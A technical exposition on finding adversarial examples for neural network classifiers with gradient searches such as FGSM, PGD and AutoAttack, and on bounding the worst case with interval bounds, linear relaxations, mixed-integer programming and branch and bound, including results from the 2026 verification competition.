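$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

A single gradient step, as in FGSM, is often enough to make an ordinary network fail. Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM with radius 0.3 lowered the accuracy of an MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. FGSM works less well when the gradient changes within the box of allowed inputs. Their robustly trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of the images correctly after FGSM, but only 45.8% after 20 smaller steps.

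FGSM fails completely on the four-input network. It starts at the centre of the box, where all four inputs equal ½ and every absolute value in $g$ is at its kink. The slopes of the two ReLUs in each pair cancel there, whatever slope the software assigns to a ReLU at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns its starting point, which is the minimum of $g$.

### Repeated steps

Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. The literature calls it PGD, for projected gradient descent, because it is the same as descending on the negative loss. The usual procedure is:

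1. Draw a starting change $\delta^0$ at random from the perturbation set $\Delta$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta^t$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ and return to $\Delta$:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

4. After $T$ steps, record the best point on the path.
5. Repeat from $K$ random starting points and keep the best point of all.

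The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ gives the point of $\Delta$ closest to where the step ended. For a box, it clips each coordinate to the box's bounds, and for images also to the range of valid pixel values. For a Euclidean ball, people usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and then shrink $\delta$ to the ball's radius if it is longer than that.

*Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, plain projected gradient steps never lower the loss and converge to a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. This point need not be the global maximum. Sign steps of a fixed size aren't guaranteed to converge even to a stationary point, because they can jump back and forth across a peak, so one keeps the best point found rather than the last.

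Opposite walls of the box are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a search can reach every point from every start only if the step size $\alpha$ times the number of steps $T$ is at least $2\varepsilon$. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, point out that 12 steps of $\varepsilon/6$ are just enough. Large steps cover more of the box, but small steps get closer to the top of a nearby peak.

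A random start avoids kinks like the one at the centre of the four-input box, and it makes restarts possible, because without it every run would be the same. Mądry and colleagues measured what extra steps and restarts add on their robust MNIST network, which FGSM left with an accuracy of 95.6%:

| | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The step size was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4 in a box 0.6 wide. This may partly explain why 100 steps did better. Restarts also helped when each run had 100 steps, so some runs had ended at local maxima too low to change the network's answer, or were still climbing.

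### The four-input network

The four-input network shows how the starting point decides the result. Its loss is

$$g(x)=|x_1-x_2|+|x_3-x_4|+2|x_2-x_3|+2|x_4-x_1|.$$

The first term of $g$ contributes $\pm1$ to the slope in $x_1$, and the last term contributes $\pm2$. The last term therefore determines the sign, so gradient ascent raises $x_1$ if it is above $x_4$ and lowers it if it is below. The same rule applies to $x_4$ relative to $x_1$, so the two always move apart until they reach opposite ends of the allowed range. The inputs $x_2$ and $x_3$ do the same. The order within each pair never changes, whatever the step size.

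Here are two runs with steps of 0.2 that differ only in the order of $x_2$ and $x_3$ at the start:

| Step | First run | $g$ | Second run | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 3.6 | (0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0.9, 0) | 5.7 | (1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 3.9 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 |

The search reaches the global maximum of 6 if exactly one of $x_1>x_4$ and $x_2>x_3$ holds at the start, and stops at 4 otherwise. From a uniformly random start, each inequality holds with probability ½, independently of the other, so the two results are equally likely. More steps don't help a run that stops at 4, and neither does another loss that increases with $g$, because the signs of the slopes stay the same. Only a new start can help, and ten random starts all miss the maximum with probability $2^{-10}$,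 or about one in a thousand.

### Thirty copies of the network

Restarts become much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Adding up the outputs of $k$ separate copies of the network, each with its own four inputs, gives another ReLU network with one hidden layer. The copies don't influence one another, so a run finds the maximum of each copy with probability ½ and of all of them with probability $2^{-k}$. With 30 copies there are 120 inputs, and the maximum is $30\times6=180$. A run reaches it with probability $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. A typical run finds the maximum of half the copies and reaches $15\times6+15\times4=150$.

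The number of copies that a run solves follows a binomial distribution, which gives the typical (median) result of the best of $K$ runs:

| Restarts $K$ | Copies solved in the best run | Best value found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 150 |
| 20 | 20 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 168 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 174 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 180 |

A single run gets within 17% of the maximum and a thousand runs get within 7%, but closing the last few per cent multiplies the number of runs needed by a million. If the limit on the loss is 140, almost any run finds a violation, but if the limit is 175, even a million restarts will probably miss the violation.

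The example makes local search look a little worse than it is, because anyone who noticed the copies could keep the best result for each one separately and would then need only about six restarts on average. In trained networks the inputs interact, so the problem usually can't be split this way.

### Closely grouped losses in trained networks

The best-known evidence for local search comes from Mądry and colleagues, who found that the many local maxima around an image have similar losses. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses had no outliers on either ordinary or robustly trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box, and between two of them the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. They conjectured that no other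 method that relies only on gradients would find much better maxima.

The same experiment on the 30 copies would show the limits of this evidence. About 96% of the 100,000 runs would end between 140 and 160, and the best would typically reach 172, while the true maximum is 180. The histogram would be narrow and without outliers. With more copies, the final values cluster even more tightly relative to their mean. At 784 inputs there are 196 copies, and a run ends at 980 on average with a standard deviation of 14. The maximum is 1,176, which is 14 standard deviations above that average. When a loss is the sum of many nearly independent parts, random restarts will give similar results whether or not they are close to the maximum.

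Trained networks need not behave like the copies. On these networks, PGD was a good guide to what stronger searches would find, since they have lowered the measured robustness only slightly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found an accuracy of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network, down from the reported 47.04%, and 88.50% for the MNIST network, down from 89.62%.

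### Why a single step works on random networks

For networks with random weights there are proofs that local search succeeds. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU or a smooth function, each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the entries of the $w_j$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt d$, and the sign of $f$ is the network's answer. They prove that with high probability one step along the gradient flips the sign, and that the length of the step doesn't need to grow with $d$. Relative to the input the change is of order $1/\sqrt d$, which for 784 pixels is a constant times 1/28.

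The output is a sum of many terms with random signs, so it is typically about 1 in size, and the gradient also has a length of about 1. The gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than $\sqrt d$, so within that range the network is almost linear. A step of length $s$ along the gradient therefore changes the output by about $s$, and a step of a few units is enough to change the output's sign. For smooth $\psi$, the gradient is nearly constant because the second derivatives are of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly. Roughly, a short step switches only about one in every $\sqrt d$ neurons, and the effects of these switches have random signs and largely cancel. For ReLU networks, a step in the fixed direction $\sum_j a_jw_j$ also works, and this direction doesn't depend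 on the input.

The ReLU theorem requires $n$ to be larger than about $d\log^2 d$ and smaller than an exponential in a small power of $d$. Daniely and Schacham had already covered networks with far fewer neurons than inputs, but neither result covers $n$ close to $d$. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider class of functions $\psi$. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers. It also shows that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows like a suitable power of $d$ computes a nearly constant function and so has no adversarial examples.

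These theorems apply to networks before training, and they concern changing the answer rather than finding the largest loss. They explain why adversarial examples are easy to find when a network is close to linear. Robust training makes networks less vulnerable to a single step, as the gap between 56.1% and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 shows. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining why such networks still fail under several steps remains a challenge, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

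### Choosing the loss

The search needs a loss whose gradient points towards wrong answers, and cross-entropy can fail at this. If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$ and $z_i$ its score before conversion to a probability (its logit), the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y).$$

The gradient is a sum of terms, one for each wrong label, which move the input towards that label and are weighted by its probability. When the network is very confident in the right answer, all these weights are tiny. This alone does no harm, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. But if the right label's logit is 110 above every other logit, the weights are at most about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the search doesn't move.

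A network's loss can saturate without the network being any more robust. For example, multiplying all its scores by 1,000 makes the loss saturate but doesn't change any of its answers. Croce and Hein found almost this situation in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the search made PGD much more effective.

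One alternative is to maximise the margin, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident, though the gradient's size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein remove this dependence with their difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the correct label first, the DLR loss is $-\tfrac24=-0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at $-0.5$, but reduces the cross-entropy from 0.14 to practically zero.

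The other weakness of the cross-entropy gradient is that it mixes the directions of all wrong labels. A targeted search raises the score of one wrong label relative to the right one, and is then repeated for other wrong labels. With ten labels there are nine such searches. They act like restarts that differ in their target label instead of their starting point. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted searches with the DLR loss lowered accuracy more than five untargeted random restarts on 35 of 36 networks. On MNIST, random restarts usually did better.

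### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the step size, loss and number of restarts for the attack that tested it themselves, and a poor choice made the defence look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four searches with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any search finds an allowed change that makes the network misclassify it.

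Two of the searches use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size to explore the whole box first and refine one peak later. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the box, and adds some momentum from the previous step. It can halve the step size only at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step search come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. The step size halves if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

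AutoAttack runs four searches. The first two use Auto-PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and then with the targeted DLR loss for each of nine target labels. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, again for nine target labels. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when they are useless.

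Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 networks suggests that the loss matters more than the step-size rule. PGD with the best fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.84% using cross-entropy and 50.42% using the margin. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 49.46% with the same losses, and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

They then tested 49 networks from recent papers on defences. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had been obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

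### How a failed search shows

The individual results show why searches had failed. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the defences after each search. The last column gives the accuracy that each defence's own paper reported.

| Defence | No change | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
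| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

For Mądry's network, both losses give almost the same accuracy, and the search without gradients finds fewer errors, as expected if the gradients are informative. For Atzmon's and Pang's networks, changing the loss reveals many more errors, so the search with cross-entropy had hardly moved. Using cross-entropy alone would have ranked Pang's network, which has no robustness at this radius, far above Mądry's.

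In Xiao's row, the search without gradients does better than both searches that use them. This is a sign of gradient masking, where something in the network or its defence makes the gradient less useful without removing the adversarial examples. An extreme case is a defence that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. The output is then constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the large changes that altered the answer before the rounding was added still alter it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had identified. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of operations without a derivative, vary at random, or be far too small or too large.

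Another sign of masking is that one large step does more damage than many small ones. Small steps should do more, since the search can correct its direction along the way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) identifies masking in networks trained only on single-step changes with a radius of 16/255, and in one network with clipped gradients. Enlarging the box is another test. With a radius of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no classifier with ten equally common labels can exceed 10% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, using only FGSM to search.

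When a defence adds randomness, the gradient changes each time it is computed, so AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at every step. With this averaging, it measured 26.3% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defence whose own paper had reported 52.8%. But counting any single failure among many attempts exaggerates a random classifier's weakness because, as *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) notes, it will eventually misclassify even an unchanged image if it is run often enough.

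Running too few steps is the easiest failure to detect, because the loss is still rising when the search stops. The same 2023 paper compares PGD with 100 and 1,000 steps, finds that accuracy drops only slightly, and concludes that the search has run long enough. This check is sensible but weak by itself. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reaches, whatever the step size. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the path of a 20-step search on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. The loss levelled off before the last step, and the average loss curves looked alike for robustly trained networks with quite different accuracies under attack. The number of steps until the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better.

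### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several radii on 1,024 images per network. Some studies still use plain PGD with a few restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests with three random starts per image, and found more errors but the same differences between the network types it compared. This is reassuring for comparing similar networks, but the table above shows that the differences can't stay the same for every pair.

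AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein presented as a minimum test for new defences, is a fixed set of searches and can miss weaknesses specific to one design. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that this has happened with defences that first clean the input with an image-generating model. Researchers had computed wrong gradients through the random cleaning process and tested each image only once, which made the defences look more robust than they were.

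Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object more generally in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high accuracy under AutoAttack may mean that the network is robust or that the search is weak, and AutoAttack gives no way to tell which. It also can't use a larger computing budget. They built their own sets of searches from existing methods, using 17 networks to decide how to divide a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. At each stage, their procedure chose the addition that improved the result most per pass. For changes within a box, it gave random restarts 45% of the smallest budget and 73% of the largest. Once each method has had one full run, more starting points are apparently the best use of extra computation.

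On 13 other networks, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack in 10 cases for the box and in 12 for the Euclidean ball. The differences for the box were small. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on a scale where 100% means finding changes as small as the whole pool can find. This suggests that similar methods would find little that AutoAttack misses on these networks. But the scale compares searches only with one another, and most of them follow gradients, so a maximum that all of them miss wouldn't lower any score.

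### Measuring whether the search has finished

Wang and colleagues propose a number that shows how close a search is to a stationary point. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. At a change $\delta$, it is the largest gain that any allowed change would bring if the loss were linear with its current gradient:

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in\Delta}\;(\delta'-\delta)\cdot\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

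For a box, the best $\delta'$ is the corner that matches the signs of the gradient, so

$$c(\delta)=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^d\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Computing this measure takes no more work than computing the gradient. It is never negative, and it is zero when the gradient vanishes or when every coordinate with a nonzero slope is already at the bound its slope points towards. The length of the gradient would not work as a measure, because the gradient is usually not zero at a maximum on the boundary of the box.

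Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a CIFAR-10 network by running ten steps of PGD and sorting the changed images into 20 groups by their value of $c$, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower values had higher average loss and lower accuracy. For individual images, $c$ fell towards zero as the search went on, while the losses settled at very different levels. A value of $c$ near zero means that further gradient steps would raise the loss little, whichever image is being searched. The loss can't be used this way, because a loss of 2 may be the maximum for one image and far below the maximum for another.

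If the loss were concave in the input, $c$ would also bound how far the current loss is below the global maximum, because a concave function never rises above its tangent plane. Without concavity, this bound can fail, as it does in the second run above. At the starting point, $(0.6,0.5,0.4,0.3)$, the gradient is $(3,1,-1,-3)$ and $c=\tfrac12\cdot8-1=3$. The run gains exactly 3, from 1 to 4, but the global maximum is 5 higher than the starting loss. At the end of the run, $(1,1,0,0)$, the gradient is $(2,2,-2,-2)$ and $c=\tfrac12\cdot8-4=0$, the same as at the global maximum.

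No measure that uses only the gradient at one point can rule out a higher loss elsewhere in the box. Two networks that agree near that point have the same $c$ there, even if one of them has a far higher loss elsewhere. A value of zero doesn't prove even a local maximum. At the centre of the four-input box, the gradient vanishes and $c=0$, although $g$ is at its minimum. A saturated cross-entropy has the same effect, so a search that never moved can look as if it had finished.

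A large or suddenly changing FOSC value is more informative. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines TRADES, a widely used robust training method that sometimes produces networks with masked gradients. In the unstable runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD barely moved, while FOSC changed sharply within one pass through the training data. Plots of the loss around the images were jagged at the stages of training when PGD overestimated the network's robustness.

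## Checking how close a found input is to the worst one

A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the largest loss. Methods for computing an upper bound range from loose ones that need very little computation to exact ones that need a great deal.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method follows a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. If each input $x_i$ lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$, a neuron's value before the ReLU, $z=w\cdot x+b$, lies in the range

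$$w\cdot c+b\;\pm\;\sum_i|w_i|\,r_i,$$

for the same reason as with a linear score. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the neuron's output. These output ranges form the box for the next layer, and so on to the end. The calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

In the four-input network, every difference such as $x_1-x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so each of the eight ReLUs outputs between 0 and 1. Their largest contributions add up to $2(1+1+2+2)=12$, twice the true maximum of 6. The sum is too large because $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ can each reach 1, but never at the same input.

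*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that the ranges are exact for the first layer, where each input can vary on its own. From the second layer on they are usually too wide, and the excess width carries over from each layer to the next.

### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation keeps some of the information about how the neurons depend on the input. Suppose that a neuron's value $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. On this range the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two end values, and above any line through zero with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

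$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

To bound the output from above, we replace each ReLU that has a positive output weight with its upper line, and each one that has a negative output weight with a lower line. The network then becomes an affine function of the input, and we can compute its maximum over a box directly. In a deeper network, we make these replacements from the last layer back to the first. The CROWN method works this way, and its successor α-CROWN also tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

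For a pair of ReLUs in the four-input network, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the upper lines are $(z+1)/2$ and $(-z+1)/2$, which sum to 1 for every $z$. Each absolute value is therefore at most 1, and the bound on $g$ is $1+1+2+2=6$. The input $(1,0,1,0)$ attains this bound, so the relaxation proves in one step that no input is worse.

For the triangle network $|x_1-x_2|+|x_2-x_3|+|x_3-x_1|$, the same lines give a bound of 3, although the maximum is 2. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z=0$, where the error is $-ul/(u-l)$. For a range from $-r$ to $r$ this error is $r/2$, so a larger box makes the relaxation worse at each undecided neuron. A larger box also usually leaves more neurons undecided.

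In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens by bounding the margin on ten MNIST images and comparing the bounds with exact values. α-CROWN's error averaged 7% of the true value's size at radius 0.01 and five times its size at radius 0.1. A version that relies partly on intervals had errors of 38% and nearly ten times the true value at the same two radii. All these bounds took about a tenth of a second or less per image, while the exact solver took 161 seconds on average at the larger radius.

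*SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that when input changes are limited by Euclidean length, α-CROWN's bounds are extremely loose in almost all of the paper's tests, especially on the largest network. It proposes a tighter relaxation whose bounds are closer to the values PGD finds. It also notes that a bound only has to be tight at radii where PGD has not found a wrong answer, because a wrong answer already shows that the network can fail at that radius and any larger one.

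### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues made the relaxation exact by giving each undecided ReLU an on/off variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1. With $y$ for the neuron's output, the constraints are

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

If $a=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge0$. If $a=0$, the first and third force $y=0$, and the second requires $z\le0$. Either way $y=\max(0,z)$. Everything is linear except the requirement that $a$ be a whole number, so maximising the margin over a box becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general solvers exist. If we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible $y$ is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation.

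The encoding needs $l$ and $u$ in advance, and tight values save a lot of work because a neuron whose range doesn't include zero is stable and needs no on/off variable. Tjeng and colleagues compute interval bounds first, and solve linear programs to narrow a neuron's range only if its sign is still undecided. On a robustly trained MNIST network with radius 0.1, their method took 3.5 seconds and explored 1.9 branches per image on average. When they computed the ranges for all valid images instead of only those in the box, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 branches.

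### Branch and bound

Solvers for these programs, and most specialised verifiers, use branch and bound. They split the problem into two branches, one where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off, and compute an upper bound on the loss in each. If a branch's bound doesn't exceed the best loss found so far, the branch can't contain a worse input, so the solver discards it and keeps splitting the others. Once every neuron's state in a branch is fixed, the network is affine there, and a linear program gives the branch's exact maximum and an input that attains it.

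We can follow this on the four-input network using only interval bounds. In the branch where $x_2\ge x_3$, the ReLU $\max(0,x_3-x_2)$ is off, so this pair contributes at most 2 instead of 4. The other branch is the mirror image. Each split thus switches off one ReLU of a pair:

| Differences whose sign is fixed | Branches | Upper bound in each |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 12 |
| $x_2-x_3$ | 2 | 10 |
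| also $x_4-x_1$ | 4 | 8 |
| also $x_1-x_2$ | 8 | 7 |
| also $x_3-x_4$ | 16 | 6 |

After four splits, all 16 branches have a bound of 6. The input $(1,0,1,0)$ attains this bound, so the proof is complete. (Two of the branches contain only inputs whose coordinates are all equal, because the four differences around the ring add up to zero and can be all at least zero, or all at most zero, only if each one is zero.) If the search had stopped at the false maximum $(1,1,0,0)$, the bracket would be 4 to 6. Solving the linear program for the branch with $x_1$ and $x_3$ above both $x_2$ and $x_4$ would then give $(1,0,1,0)$, because $g$ equals $3(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4)$ there.

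The number of splits needed depends on the limit being checked. Two splits are enough to prove that $g$ never exceeds 8, and none are needed to rule out a limit of 5 once a search has found the value 6. The order of the splits also affects how quickly the upper bound falls. Starting with the two differences of weight 1 would lower it to 11 and then 10, instead of 10 and then 8.

The procedure needs fewer branches when the bounds are better. On the triangle network, the linear relaxation first gives a bound of 3, and fixing the sign of $x_1-x_2$ doesn't lower it. In the branch $x_1\ge x_2\ge x_3$, the first two terms add up to $x_1-x_3$, which is at most 1, so the bound falls to 2. Where $x_2$ is smaller than both $x_1$ and $x_3$, the bound stays at 3 until one more split decides which of those two is larger. The procedure ends with six branches, one for each order of the three inputs, and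 the bound is 2 in each.

In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of branches, so $k$ of them can produce $2^k$ branches. The four-input network has eight undecided neurons but needs only four splits, because the two ReLUs in a pair always have opposite states. Thirty copies of it have 120 differences, and interval bounds would need $2^{120}$, or about $10^{36}$, branches to prove the maximum of 180. Li and colleagues saw this growth on 100 CIFAR-10 images. As the number of on/off variables approached 180, a mixed-integer solver's running time grew from a fraction of a second to hundreds of seconds, and many runs hit the 2,500-second limit.

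When the best value found is below the proven upper bound, either or both may differ from the true maximum. For the thirty copies, the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 180 at once, while the best of a thousand gradient searches typically reaches 168. The true maximum is 180, so more restarts would help. For thirty copies of the triangle network, every gradient search from a random start reaches the true maximum of 60, but the relaxation gives 90. A better verifier would help here, because proving that 60 is the maximum by splitting the whole sum would take $6^{30}$ branches.

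### What exact answers show about local search

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to compute the exact error rate of an MNIST network under changes within a box. At radius 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Their program also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested. It could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because a large fraction of them were stable within the box.

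Marro and Lombardi used the same program to measure the errors of their seven attacks, which were small. In a test at a fixed radius, overestimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example by a few per cent changes the result only for inputs whose true distance is just below that radius. For example, if an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, a test at radius 0.1 is wrong only for inputs whose true distance is between 0.096 and 0.1. The error in the distance was below 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A lighter version of the attacks, which ran for eight hours on one desktop computer, did about as well as the full version.

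The figures are encouraging, but the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the experiment still took around 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the exact solver had not proved an optimum. These images are probably harder than average, so the attacks may do worse on them.

Li and colleagues found larger gaps for PGD. On their CIFAR-10 images, PGD's margin missed the reference value by an average of 0.17 at radius 0.01 and 0.20 at radius 0.03. The gap at the smaller radius was about a third of the size of the true value. However, the PGD runs took only 0.002 seconds on average, so the comparison is better evidence about quick searches than about thorough ones.

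Their own search is also a local method. It writes each undecided neuron as $z=p-q$, where $p$ and $q$ are not negative and their product is zero, so that $p$ is the ReLU's output, and passes the resulting equations to a general nonlinear solver. It came within 0.0005 and 0.003 of the reference value, so a better local search can find nearly all of what a quick PGD run misses, though it takes up to 30 seconds per image. On one hard image, where the mixed-integer solver needed more than 2,000 seconds, this search had almost reached the maximum early on, and nearly all of the later progress came from lowering the upper bound.

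### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers now handle far larger networks than those in Marro and Lombardi's experiment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit, such as 116 seconds for the aircraft networks below. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%); it proved the property in 1,982 of them and found violations in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

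One entrant, SuperSimple, is useful for judging how well local search works. It runs PGD and then tries a linear relaxation without splitting. The table compares the violations it found with those the winner found.

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Solved by winner | Violations: winner | Violations: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 47 | 38 |
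| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 662 | 662 |
| Malware classification | 4,000 | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 29 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 33 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 38 | 35 |
| SoundnessBench | 12,000 | 1.7 million | 60 | 98.3% | 45 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 0 | – |
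| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0 | – |

The strongest evidence for local search comes from the sentence and malware classifiers. The winner settled every problem in these sets, so we know that PGD missed no violations. On the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, PGD missed nine of 47 violations. On CIFAR-100, it found every violation the winner found, but 40 problems remained unsolved and may contain violations that both missed. Several verifiers also begin with their own gradient search, which makes agreement between the two columns more likely.

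SoundnessBench deliberately hides counterexamples in its networks to defeat PGD, and PGD found none of the 45 that the winner found. This proves that gradient search can fail completely on an image-sized network and that a verifier can detect the failure, though nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. The number of undecided neurons, the kinds of operation in the network and the size of the perturbation set matter more. Solve rates also depend on who chose the problems. The winner solved only 63% of a new set of 60 problems, at least half of which had taken it over 100 seconds in earlier runs.

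A verifier's proof can also be wrong because of bugs in its code. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers can check a violation by running the network, but they accept a claim that none exists unless another entrant refutes it, because they usually don't know the right answer. ACT received full marks for claiming to prove all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, because nobody produced a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its result needs confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

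### An order of checks

A single violation shows that the network is unsafe, so it makes sense to start with the searches that need little compute and attempt proofs, which need more, only where those searches find nothing.

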